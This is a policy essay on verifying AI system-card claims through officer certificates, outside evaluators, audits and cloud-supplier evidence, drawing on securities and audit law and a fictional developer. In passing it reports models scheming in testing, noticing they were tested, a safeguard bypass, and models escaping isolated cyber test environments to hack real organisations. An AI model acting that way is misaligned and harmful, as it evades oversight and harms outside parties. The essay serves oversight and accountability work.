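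Addressing that criticism would take rules about what a company must do and outsiders who check the tests. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says California trusts developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to verify what they say. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. Officers' certificates would strengthen only the trust side of this approach, so an outside auditor should not count a certificate as evidence that a claim is true. The Facebook order has a similar safeguard, since the assessor's findings may not rest primarily on management's assertions.

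Larkfield can also limit the false comfort by printing the known gaps on the same page as the signatures and keeping the certificate out of launch posts and sales material. That will help customers who open the card, but someone who hears only that "the chief executive has certified Wren 3" will probably still think the officers vouched for the model.

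## Relying on outside evaluators

Larkfield's chief executive can question the company's own testers, read their records and hold up a launch until they answer, but an outside evaluator does not report to the chief executive. Suppose one of the material claims in the Wren 3 card comes from Tarn, an invented testing firm: "Independent testers found that Wren 3 could not complete a simulated attack on a company network." The officers who sign the card did not run this test and may never have seen the tasks.

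Larkfield's executives can still certify that Tarn made the finding and agrees with the wording, that Larkfield has correctly described the model and the access it gave Tarn, and that they know of nothing that casts doubt on the result. They cannot certify that the finding is right. Securities law divides responsibility between a company and its experts in a similar way.

### How securities law treats experts

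The registration statement that a company files to sell shares to the public may rely partly on an expert's work, such as an engineer's estimate of an oil company's reserves. If the company names the expert as having prepared or certified part of the statement, Section 7 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires it to file the expert's written consent. SEC Rule 436 extends this requirement to any expert's report that the company quotes or summarizes in the statement.

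Section 11 makes consenting experts liable to investors for a material falsehood in their part of the filing, unless they investigated it reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. Directors and signing officers have an easier defence for the expert's part than for the rest, because they need to show only that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to. The company has neither defence. In 2004, in the investors' lawsuit over WorldCom, a federal judge ruled that the banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds could not rely blindly on its audited accounts if red flags should have made them look further.

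By the same reasoning, Larkfield's officers could rely on Tarn until they learned something that contradicted it. If Larkfield's own testers had run a similar attack and succeeded, the officers would have to resolve the conflict before citing Tarn.

These sections do not cover a system card on a website. They might apply if a developer quoted an evaluator in a prospectus, but the statute refers to people "whose profession gives authority" to their statements, and AI evaluation has no licence or standard qualification. SEC staff also do not require consent if a company presents a conclusion as management's own and says only that it considered an outside report. A system card can do the same with a phrase like "we concluded, after outside testing". Larkfield should show Tarn that sentence too, because readers will assume Tarn agreed.

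Developers could adopt the consent rule by contract immediately. Liability would be harder to adopt, because evaluators might refuse to be named. Credit-rating agencies refused in 2010, when Congress removed an exemption that had let companies print ratings in registration statements without the agencies' consent. SEC rules required some bond issuers to disclose ratings, so the SEC's staff had to let those issuers omit them. Investors kept using the ratings, but nobody was liable for them under section 11. Small non-profit evaluators have much less money than a rating agency and would have more reason to refuse.

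Auditors who use specialists face a problem closer to that of Larkfield's evaluation lead. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standards require an auditor who hires, for example, a property valuer to assess the valuer's knowledge and skill, and any relationship with the audited company that could affect the valuer's objectivity. The auditor must also examine the valuer's data, methods and assumptions, and do so more closely where the risk of error is greater. The auditor remains responsible for the audit opinion. Larkfield's evaluation lead should run the same checks on Tarn before the committee relies on the finding.

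A consent form for the Wren 3 card could cover six subjects:

| Subject | What Tarn confirms | Tarn's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The exact sentence, in every document that will contain it | Replace "could not" with "did not, in 20 attempts" |
| Scope | What it tested and what it left out | One simulated network; no cloud services |
| Time | How long it had access | Eight working days |
| Model version | Which version it tested | A snapshot from 30 working days before release |
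| Access | What it could see and switch off | Safeguards off; no access to the model's written reasoning |
| Publication | Whether it can publish without approval | Yes, after Larkfield has had five days to ask for the removal of dangerous or secret details |

Tarn's change to the wording matters because "could not" rules out a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and Tarn's test does not. Such a model would fail 20 times in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

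Another problem is that Tarn tested an older snapshot than the one Larkfield froze for release, so Larkfield must either say so in the card or delay the card until Tarn repeats the test.

### The limits evaluators state, and whether the cards repeat them

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good example of a developer disclosing the limits of an outside evaluation. Apollo Research had access to early versions of the model less than two weeks before the release. It found no new instances of egregious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little without long further experiments and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the card and stated that the testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. A launch post that said only "tested by Apollo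 Research" would have been true but misleading.

Anthropic had also published unwelcome advice in the Claude Opus 4 card in 2025. Apollo had found so much scheming in an early snapshot that it advised against deploying that version, even internally. In the card, Anthropic explained why it believed it had largely fixed the problem.

Sometimes an evaluator publishes the limits of its testing too late for the developer to include them in the model card. When Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it announced that the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom had tested the model. The institutes published their joint report four weeks later and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. In the meantime, customers could know that the institutes had tested the model but not what they had found.

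The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), described a different limit in April 2026. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a way around the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because it had received a misconfigured one. "We fixed the weakness that outside testers found" would accurately summarize this episode, but readers would probably assume that the testers had checked the fix.

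METR wrote in its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple agent software, and that more effort would probably produce higher scores. Such a score is closer to a minimum than a best estimate. It can show that a model has a capability, but it is weak evidence that the model falls short of a danger threshold, which is the claim a system card usually needs to support. Larkfield's register should therefore record whether the evaluator regards each score as a minimum, a best estimate or neither, as with the time horizon that METR could not measure robustly for GPT-5.6 Sol.

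*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, found that some system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms or do not name them, and that many omit details of the method. Most evaluators have the same access as an ordinary customer. A signed consent form would force developers to name the evaluator and describe its access, but a developer could avoid the form by not mentioning the evaluation. The register should therefore list every outside evaluation of a model, including those that the card omits.

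### A failure of a shared control

To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, developers give them a simulated target, which must be cut off from the internet. In 2026 this isolation failed in tests run by Irregular, a security company that several developers use. Models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) gives the fullest account. Irregular owned the test environment, and Anthropic supplied the instructions telling the model it had no internet access. The two companies had misunderstood each other about whether the model had access, and nobody compared the instructions with the actual connections before the tests began.

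The earliest incidents date from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Infosecurity Magazine later counted four such cases at Anthropic.

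Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, which lists OpenAI among them. The developers then described what seems to have been the same fault in quite different ways:

| Developer | When the tests took place | When the public learned | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | July 30, from Anthropic's own report | A misunderstanding with Irregular; Anthropic approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible |
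| Meta | Not given | Early August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | May | September 18, after a newspaper report | Its model stopped by itself, and its safety checks worked as intended |

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation Meta gave in a statement to CNN. That explanation may well be accurate about who made the mistake, but it leaves out why Meta did not notice. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a contractor is still responsible for checking where the contractor runs it.

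Google argued that it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). However, the isolation had failed, and the model's decision to stop was a separate safeguard that acted later. A disclosure committee would also have had to ask whether Google had published anything describing those tests as isolated. Google did inform the three companies and the authorities.

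Irregular says it has fixed all known issues, but its account gave no dates, did not name the people responsible for the repairs and included no criteria that others could check. A critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular was still auditing the incidents at that point, and it promised a paper on good practice without saying when it would appear.

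Sharing one evaluator exposed several developers to the same fault, but it probably also helped them learn of it sooner. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular informed the other developers at about the same time. Had each developer used a different firm with the same weakness, Google might not have learned of its May incidents until it ran its own review. The case for more evaluators is still strong. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes a single startup that the top laboratories all trusted, so one error there could affect most of the industry.

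Larkfield's contract with Tarn should make Tarn responsible for isolating the test and a named Larkfield engineer responsible for checking it. Before the first run, the engineer tries to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and records that the attempt failed. Someone at Larkfield reads the network logs every day during the test, and each company must tell the other about a breach within one working day. Larkfield's officers can then rely on their own company's records, as well as Tarn's word, when they certify that the test was isolated.

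### Audits, compliance reviews and evaluators inside the company

An evaluation like Tarn's covers one capability of one model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since a reassuring test of the best-known model says nothing about a riskier one that the company uses internally. Their four assurance levels describe how much a reader can conclude from an audit:

| Level | Typical length and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
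|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Hidden models, deliberate concealment, and abilities that only skilled testers can draw out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; test logs, decision records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
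| 3, high | Several years; every model and decision | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

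The first two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, so for now an audit would mainly catch mistakes and careless work. They place METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at level 1. No card should include the phrase "independently audited" without the level, or readers may wrongly assume that the auditor looked for fraud.

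The cost figures are loose estimates, but money is probably not the main obstacle. A developer with one major release every 110 days would need about 3.3 audits a year. At level 1, those audits would cost $1 million to $2 million in total, which is at most 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold in state law.

In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A separate adequacy review covers whether the framework is any good. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) compare possible reviewers, including the large accounting firms, evaluation firms such as METR, and law firms. They suggest that a company starting out could hire an accounting firm, while a more ambitious one would pair it with an evaluation firm. By 2025, Anthropic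 and G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

A compliance review helps most with safety claims like line 43 of Larkfield's register, which says that the company applied the safeguards its framework requires. It helps very little with line 42, on the biological threshold, unless the framework specifies the test. Homewood and colleagues also think that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not told senior management, though others may censor themselves. But in the most minimal version they describe, the reviewer considers only material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place without publishing a result. An officer could truthfully certify that such a review happened without telling readers whether the company complied.

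Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for an extended period but remain employees of an outside organisation. In September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they could see a result like B-14 when the testers obtain it and compare it with the draft card before publication. An auditor who arrives once a year would find the discrepancy months after customers had read the card.

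Evaluators stationed inside an AI laboratory may gradually lose their independence. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. He reported in 2009 that examiners had become too deferential to the banks and that the New York Fed discouraged disagreement. Evaluators at an AI laboratory would also work beside people they like, and the laboratory might be their next employer. Rotating them every year or two would help, but it would remove people who have only just learned how the company works.

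Embedded evaluators also create a new kind of implied claim. If a card says evaluators worked inside Larkfield throughout the development of Wren 3, readers will assume the evaluators approved the card. Larkfield should ask them for the same consent form as Tarn. The form should state which claims they reviewed, what the company refused to show them, and whether they may publish a disagreement.

### Who checks the evaluators

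The company that wants a good result usually chooses and pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues partly blame the audit failures at Enron and at Wirecard, a German payments company, on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and developers. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

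An experiment in India suggests that how outside evaluators are paid matters a great deal. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

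The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from payment alone. Repeating a pollution reading is much cheaper than repeating a test of a frontier model. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors, which AI does not have yet. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, and Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. If a regulator had only three or four qualified firms to choose from, several of them might already work for the developer as evaluators or advisers.

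Licensing could keep out unqualified firms, but it would make the shortage worse at first. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed that anyone auditing AI systems under state law enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of auditors and take complaints about misconduct. This is closer to a register than a licence. It would help a developer identify auditors and learn whether anyone has complained about them, but not whether they can run a good biological test.

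The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Commerce Department license the verifiers that the largest developers must retain. An August article in Fortune (2026) that favours the bill argues that this would create a market for verification and attract engineers to the field. That seems plausible, since few people will train for work that no developer is required to buy. But a developer that retains its own verifier can look for a lenient one, so the licence would protect the public only if the department inspects the verifiers' work and withdraws licences when that work falls short. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audits, wants auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance", according to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy. Such liability would resemble that of experts under section 11 and could likewise deter small firms.

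The White House accord asks each company to use an external auditor or evaluator but sets no rules for choosing one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her example is a firm that helps design the safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and adds that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors.

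Both executives' firms sell assessments of this kind, and strict qualification rules could favour established firms like theirs over newer ones that know more about frontier models. But their description of the accord is accurate. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also notes that the accord names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test.

According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, members of the Trump administration doubted the groups best suited to outside evaluation because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An evaluator with strong views about AI risk might exaggerate a danger, and one that depends on a developer's fees might play it down. Publishing the method and raw scores, where safe, would let people who distrust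 an evaluator check its results, which they cannot do with only a declaration of independence.

Until a regulator takes on this work, Larkfield could disclose alongside Tarn's finding who chose Tarn, how much Larkfield paid, what share of Tarn's revenue that represents, and whether Tarn has advised Larkfield on its safeguards. If Larkfield provides 60 percent of Tarn's revenue, the finding may still be sound, but the signing officers should ask a second evaluator to repeat the test before relying on the finding for a material claim.

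## Relying on compute suppliers and other providers

If Larkfield's officers doubt Tarn's finding, they can ask another evaluator to repeat the test. They cannot do this for line 57 of the register, one of the four material claims about safeguards: "We protect the weights of Wren 3 to security level 3." Larkfield keeps the weights on rented computers, so part of the evidence for this claim is in the records of other companies, which may not know about the system card.

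### Claims that depend on other companies' records

| Published claim | Supplier | Evidence the supplier holds |
|---|---|---|
| "We protect the weights to security level 3" | Cloud host, data-centre operator, chip maker | Which of their own staff could reach the weights |
| "We tested the model without internet access" | Evaluator or cloud host | How it connected the test network, which went wrong at Irregular in 2026 |
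| "We trained the model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations" | Cloud hosts | Invoices for chip time |
| "Only verified customers can use the cybersecurity tools" | Cloud platforms that resell the model | Who the customers are |
| "Specialists removed weapons research from the training data" | Data contractor | Who did the work and what they removed |

The claim about training compute shows how two companies' records fit together. Suppose Larkfield says that it trained a smaller model, Wren 3 Lite, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would keep that model outside California's definition of a frontier model. The cloud host's invoice shows 64.8 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the upper limit for the run is:

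64.8 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so the real figure is lower. The claim is true if the chips averaged less than 43 percent of their top speed, and only Larkfield's logs show whether they did. An auditor would therefore need both the host's invoice and Larkfield's logs. If Larkfield had split the run between two hosts, neither invoice would show the total.

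Claims about who can use a model are harder to check because developers sell much of their service through other companies. Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which also collect the customers' payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the share was 48 percent with Microsoft included, according to Mint's *Explained*. Another company may therefore hold the best record of who the customer is for nearly half of Anthropic's sales.

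Data contractors can make a developer's claim false without the developer noticing. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which prepares training data, had kept confidential projects for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. A developer that claimed only approved staff could see such material would have been wrong.

### How far a company's controls reach

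The section 302 certificate covers a company and its consolidated subsidiaries, the businesses whose accounts it combines with its own. The SEC accepts that a company's disclosure controls over businesses it does not control will be much more limited. For example, a company that owns 30 percent of another usually reports its share of the other's profit as a single figure. SEC staff expect the company to have controls over how it records that figure, perhaps including a request for audited accounts each year, but do not require it to evaluate the other company's controls. Auditors take the same approach under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing financial controls.

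The rules for outsourced work are stricter. If a company hires a payroll firm, its managers remain responsible for assessing the controls over payroll. They may rely on an independent auditor's report on the payroll firm, but not if they hired the company's own auditor to write it.

Renting computers to store model weights is more like outsourcing payroll than owning a stake in another business, because Larkfield makes the security claim in its own name and chose to hire someone else to do part of the work.

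In a 2004 published answer, the SEC staff said that managers could not leave a process out of their assessment because a supplier refused to provide either a report or access and the company had no other way to check the work. Managers had to decide whether the gap was serious enough to call their controls ineffective. The staff dropped this answer in a 2007 revision, and such answers were never binding rules. The reasoning still suits safety claims, because under it the company that publishes a claim must account for a supplier's refusal.

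The staff did let a company leave an older entity's controls out of its assessment if it had to include the entity in its accounts but had no power to inspect it. The company had to tell investors about the exclusion and give the entity's assets, revenue and income. Larkfield could likewise disclose that it has not evaluated its data-centre operator's controls, and that four of the six copies of the Wren 3 weights are in that operator's buildings.

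### Reading a service-organisation report

A cloud host cannot let thousands of customers inspect its buildings, so it hires an independent auditor and gives every customer the same service-organisation report. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' accounts, while a SOC 2 report covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to CLA's *Frequently Asked Questions About SAS 70 Versus SSAE 18 and SSAE 16*. Larkfield needs a SOC 2 report for line 57. The auditing standards described here concern financial audits, but the same precautions apply.

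Both kinds of report come in two types. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the supplier designed its controls suitably and had them in place on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, a type 1 report gives no evidence that the controls worked. If Larkfield's host offers only a type 1 report, Larkfield knows that the host has a rule against administrators copying customers' files, but not whether administrators follow it.

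A type 2 report can also leave out the company that guards the machines, since many hosts rent space in buildings that someone else runs. PCAOB's *AI 18* (here "AI" stands for "auditing interpretation") lets the host choose between two methods. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the building operator's controls. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes them and says so. The host ordinarily need not name the operator, so Larkfield might have to ask who it is.

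The supplier's auditor may also assume that customers do their part, for instance by closing the accounts of staff who leave. AS 2201 requires the customer's auditor to check that they do. Capital One, an American bank, failed to do its part when it set up a firewall wrongly. In 2019 an intruder used that firewall to take data on about 100 million people from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud. Capital One paid an $80 million penalty. A report on Amazon's controls would not have revealed the bank's mistake.

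Professional auditors overlook these points too. The Center for Audit Quality (2017), which represents US audit firms, listed failures in audits of securities brokers where the auditors relied on service-organisation reports. Some auditors had not tested the controls that the report left to the customer, and some had no evidence about the supplier's own suppliers.

The host's report may also be out of date. If Larkfield releases Wren 3 in March and the report covers the year to the previous September, the host's controls will have gone untested for at least five months. Hosts often fill such a gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor checks the letter. AS 2201 calls for more evidence as the gap grows and as the supplier's work becomes more important.

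The list of exceptions can be more informative than the auditor's overall opinion. The auditor must report relevant exceptions, along with the sample size, even for a control that passed. If one of 25 sampled administrators kept access after changing jobs, the true failure rate could be as high as 15 percent, by the calculation Larkfield's tester used.

An auditor who relies on a service-organisation report may not cite it to share responsibility for the audit opinion. Larkfield should follow the same rule. It can name Tarn as the source of a finding, but a sentence such as "our cloud provider has passed a SOC 2 audit" would invite readers to treat the host's general audit as proof of level 3. Readers usually could not check this, because hosts share SOC 2 reports in confidence.

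### Tracing the claim about the weights

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. A system at level 3 should be able to stop organised criminals and malicious insiders. Insiders include staff at Halden, the fictional cloud host, and at its contractors, so Larkfield's own records are not enough to support a claim to meet level 3.

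| Company | What it has to do | Who holds the evidence | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Limit who can copy the weights, keep the encryption keys, and watch for large outgoing files | Larkfield has the access logs and key records | A researcher makes a copy on a server that nobody logs |
| Halden | Stop its administrators from reading customers' files and memory | Halden keeps the logs; Larkfield gets a type 2 report | The report is five months old, covers general controls, and carves out the data-centre operator |
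| Data-centre operator | Guard the building, record visitors, and destroy old disks | The operator keeps the records and sends Halden a summary | Larkfield has no contract with the operator |
| Chip maker | Supply built-in software without hidden weaknesses, and protect the keys that sign it | Larkfield can check a signed message from each chip; the chip maker keeps its development records | The signature shows which software is running, not whether it is secure |

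The signed message is the only outside evidence that Larkfield can check directly. Some recent chips can keep data encrypted in memory and prove to a customer which software they run. Larkfield could encrypt the weights itself and release the key only to chips that pass this check. It would then have to trust far fewer of Halden's staff. However, academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to an Intel server could extract its signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. The evidence from the chip is therefore only as reliable as the data centre's physical security, for which Larkfield has the weakest evidence.

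Larkfield's officers could certify a narrower statement than line 57: "Our own controls over the Wren 3 weights meet level 3. An independent auditor tested our cloud host's general security controls up to September. We have not verified the controls of the company that runs the data centre." Security staff may object that the last sentence helps attackers. Larkfield can leave out the operator's name and location, but if it drops the sentence, it has to drop the claim that the whole chain meets level 3.

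### Contract terms that extend control

Larkfield cannot give orders to Halden's staff, so it must get the evidence through its contract. Banks already negotiate such terms because their regulators require them to. New York's cybersecurity rule, which also requires the annual certificate, makes banks and insurers adopt a written policy on their suppliers' security. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out what financial companies' technology contracts must contain.

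| Term | What Larkfield should ask for | New York rule | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Access to the relevant logs and staff every year and after any incident | Periodic assessment of suppliers, but no set right of access | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit where the service supports a critical function |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of any unauthorised access, even if nobody knows whether the intruder copied anything | Policy must address suppliers' notices; the bank has 72 hours to tell the regulator | Supplier must help the customer deal with an incident |
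| Subcontractors | Their names, and the same duties for each of them | No set term | Contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract critical functions, and on what conditions |
| Supplier's signature | A quarterly statement by the manager who runs the controls | Policy must address the supplier's promises about its security | No set term |
| Exit | A right to leave if the supplier refuses an audit or hides an incident | No set term | Termination rights, with a transition period for critical functions |

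The supplier's quarterly statement extends Larkfield's sub-certifications beyond its own staff. It could read:

> During the quarter, the controls in Annex A worked as described, except as listed in Annex B. I asked the managers of those controls, and every subcontractor in Annex C, whether they knew of any unauthorised access to systems that hold Larkfield's model weights. I have reported every case to Larkfield.

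Halden may refuse to write a separate statement for one customer. It might more readily sign a common quarterly statement that updates its type 2 report for all customers that store model weights with it.

The EU's DORA rules also forbid financial companies from relying only on service-organisation reports over time when a service supports a critical function. Regulators can inspect the largest suppliers directly and impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities designated 19 critical technology providers subject to these powers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data-centre operator Equinix.

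Larkfield isn't a bank, so neither rule protects it. But banks that build Wren 3 into important services will demand these terms from Larkfield, and Larkfield can tell Halden that it needs matching terms to keep those customers.

### Anthropic's contracts and its remaining leverage

Contract terms work only if the customer has leverage when the supplier refuses. Anthropic is one of the largest buyers of computing power in the world, so its disclosures are a good test of this. The table combines Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which describes a September draft of the company's prospectus, with later reports on the public filing and the listing.

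| Supplier | Reported commitment | Way out | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Only if a party defaults | Investor |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall | Investor, reseller and competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only after a material breach by Amazon | Investor, reseller and competitor |
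| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only after a material breach that Microsoft fails to repair | Investor, reseller and competitor |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice | Competitor |

The first four commitments total about $414 billion, or 80 percent of the $518 billion in the draft. The draft put SpaceX's share at $84.5 billion, and the public filing raised it, according to the Hindustan Times. The Tech Portal reported that by the amended filing of November 2, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. These totals are calculated on different bases, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against directly comparing two earlier totals.

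SpaceX is the only supplier in the table that Anthropic could leave fairly quickly. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, a 90-day notice period would cost around $9.3 billion. Before the deal reached its present size, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would add $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX could also respond to a demanding audit request by giving notice itself, since either side could end the original agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

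Anthropic's leverage over Amazon and Microsoft depends largely on how their contracts define a material breach. If the definition includes a refused audit or a concealed security incident, Anthropic can threaten to stop paying. If it covers only failures to deliver computing power, Anthropic would have to keep paying a host that will not show its records. Developers should settle the definition before signing, because a supplier with guaranteed payment has little reason to renegotiate it.

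Anthropic can also choose where to put its most sensitive weights. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its reported commitments cover how much it spends, so it could keep its most capable model with the hosts that provide the best evidence and use the others for less sensitive work. A shortage of computing power limits this option, since Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. But it is still growing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more capacity than it has ordered, so it could ask for better terms in each new order.

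Hosts often refuse customer audits to protect their other customers' secrets. Amazon has dedicated its Rainier data-centre campus to Anthropic's models, so this concern applies much less there and the site should be easier to inspect than most.

Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. They have a strong reason to protect its model weights, because they would lose heavily if someone stole its best model. They have less reason to help Anthropic disclose a security failure, which could lower the value of their shares and embarrass their cloud businesses. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Amazon has no voting shares or board seat, according to Mint, but it can still influence Anthropic, which depends on it for both computing power and sales.

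A developer with a hundred staff has none of this leverage and will probably have to accept a host's standard terms. It can still encrypt its weights, read the exceptions in the host's report, and decline to certify claims it cannot check.

### Whether the large clouds are the weak link

A cloud company could fairly reply that developers should examine their own practices first. Auditors test the large clouds every year against established security criteria, and banks, hospitals and governments rely on the results. Frontier developers have no comparable record, since outside audits of their safety practices have barely begun. A developer's researchers also need daily access to the weights, while few employees of a cloud host should ever need it.

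That argument is strong for ordinary theft. Capital One's own error as a cloud customer exposed its data, and many cloud breaches start the same way. If Larkfield has a limited budget, it should fix its own access logs before it negotiates over Halden's.

The argument is weaker against a determined state. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. A government review board concluded the next year that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's cloud services had passed independent audits for years, but those audits covered the controls Microsoft described to its auditors and were not designed to show that a service could withstand a foreign intelligence agency. A service-organisation report is therefore reasonable support for a claim about level 3, but poor support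 for a claim about level 5, which concerns the most capable states.

Suppliers also have different track records. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, two much smaller cloud companies, according to Mowshowitz. If a developer makes a claim about every copy of its model weights, the strength of that claim is limited by the evidence from the least tested host.

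Anthropic is also moving from cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. This reduces the number of providers it relies on and gives its officers more power to inspect what they certify. But equipment that Anthropic runs itself does not come with a cloud company's type 2 report, so Anthropic will have to hire an auditor to test the controls on that equipment or ask readers to trust its own account of them.

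## Correcting claims that prove wrong

Larkfield released Wren 3 without settling line 42 and promised to rewrite and rerun the 30 biological tasks in which the model had suspected a test. Wren 3 had solved only 6 of them. Suppose the new results arrive on April 1, about three weeks after release, and show that the model solved 18. Its total rises from 112 to 124 of the 200 tasks, or 62 percent. Larkfield's own rule sets the biological threshold at 60 percent, so the model reaches it.

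The system card was accurate when Larkfield published it, because it left open whether Wren 3 was below the company's biological threshold. But the sales team had also printed a brochure describing the model as "below our biological threshold", which nobody at Larkfield had established. The brochure never entered the claims register. Securities law treats these two documents differently.

### What a listed company has to do

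Courts generally accept that a company has a duty to correct a statement once it learns that the statement was false when made. They disagree about whether it also has a duty to update a statement that was true at first but that later events have made misleading. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a duty to update in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995) because it thought fraud should depend on what the speaker knew when speaking. The appeals court in New York was more receptive in a 1993 case against Time Warner. The company had announced that it was looking for partners to help pay its debts, but had not mentioned that it was also considering a share issue that would dilute its existing owners.

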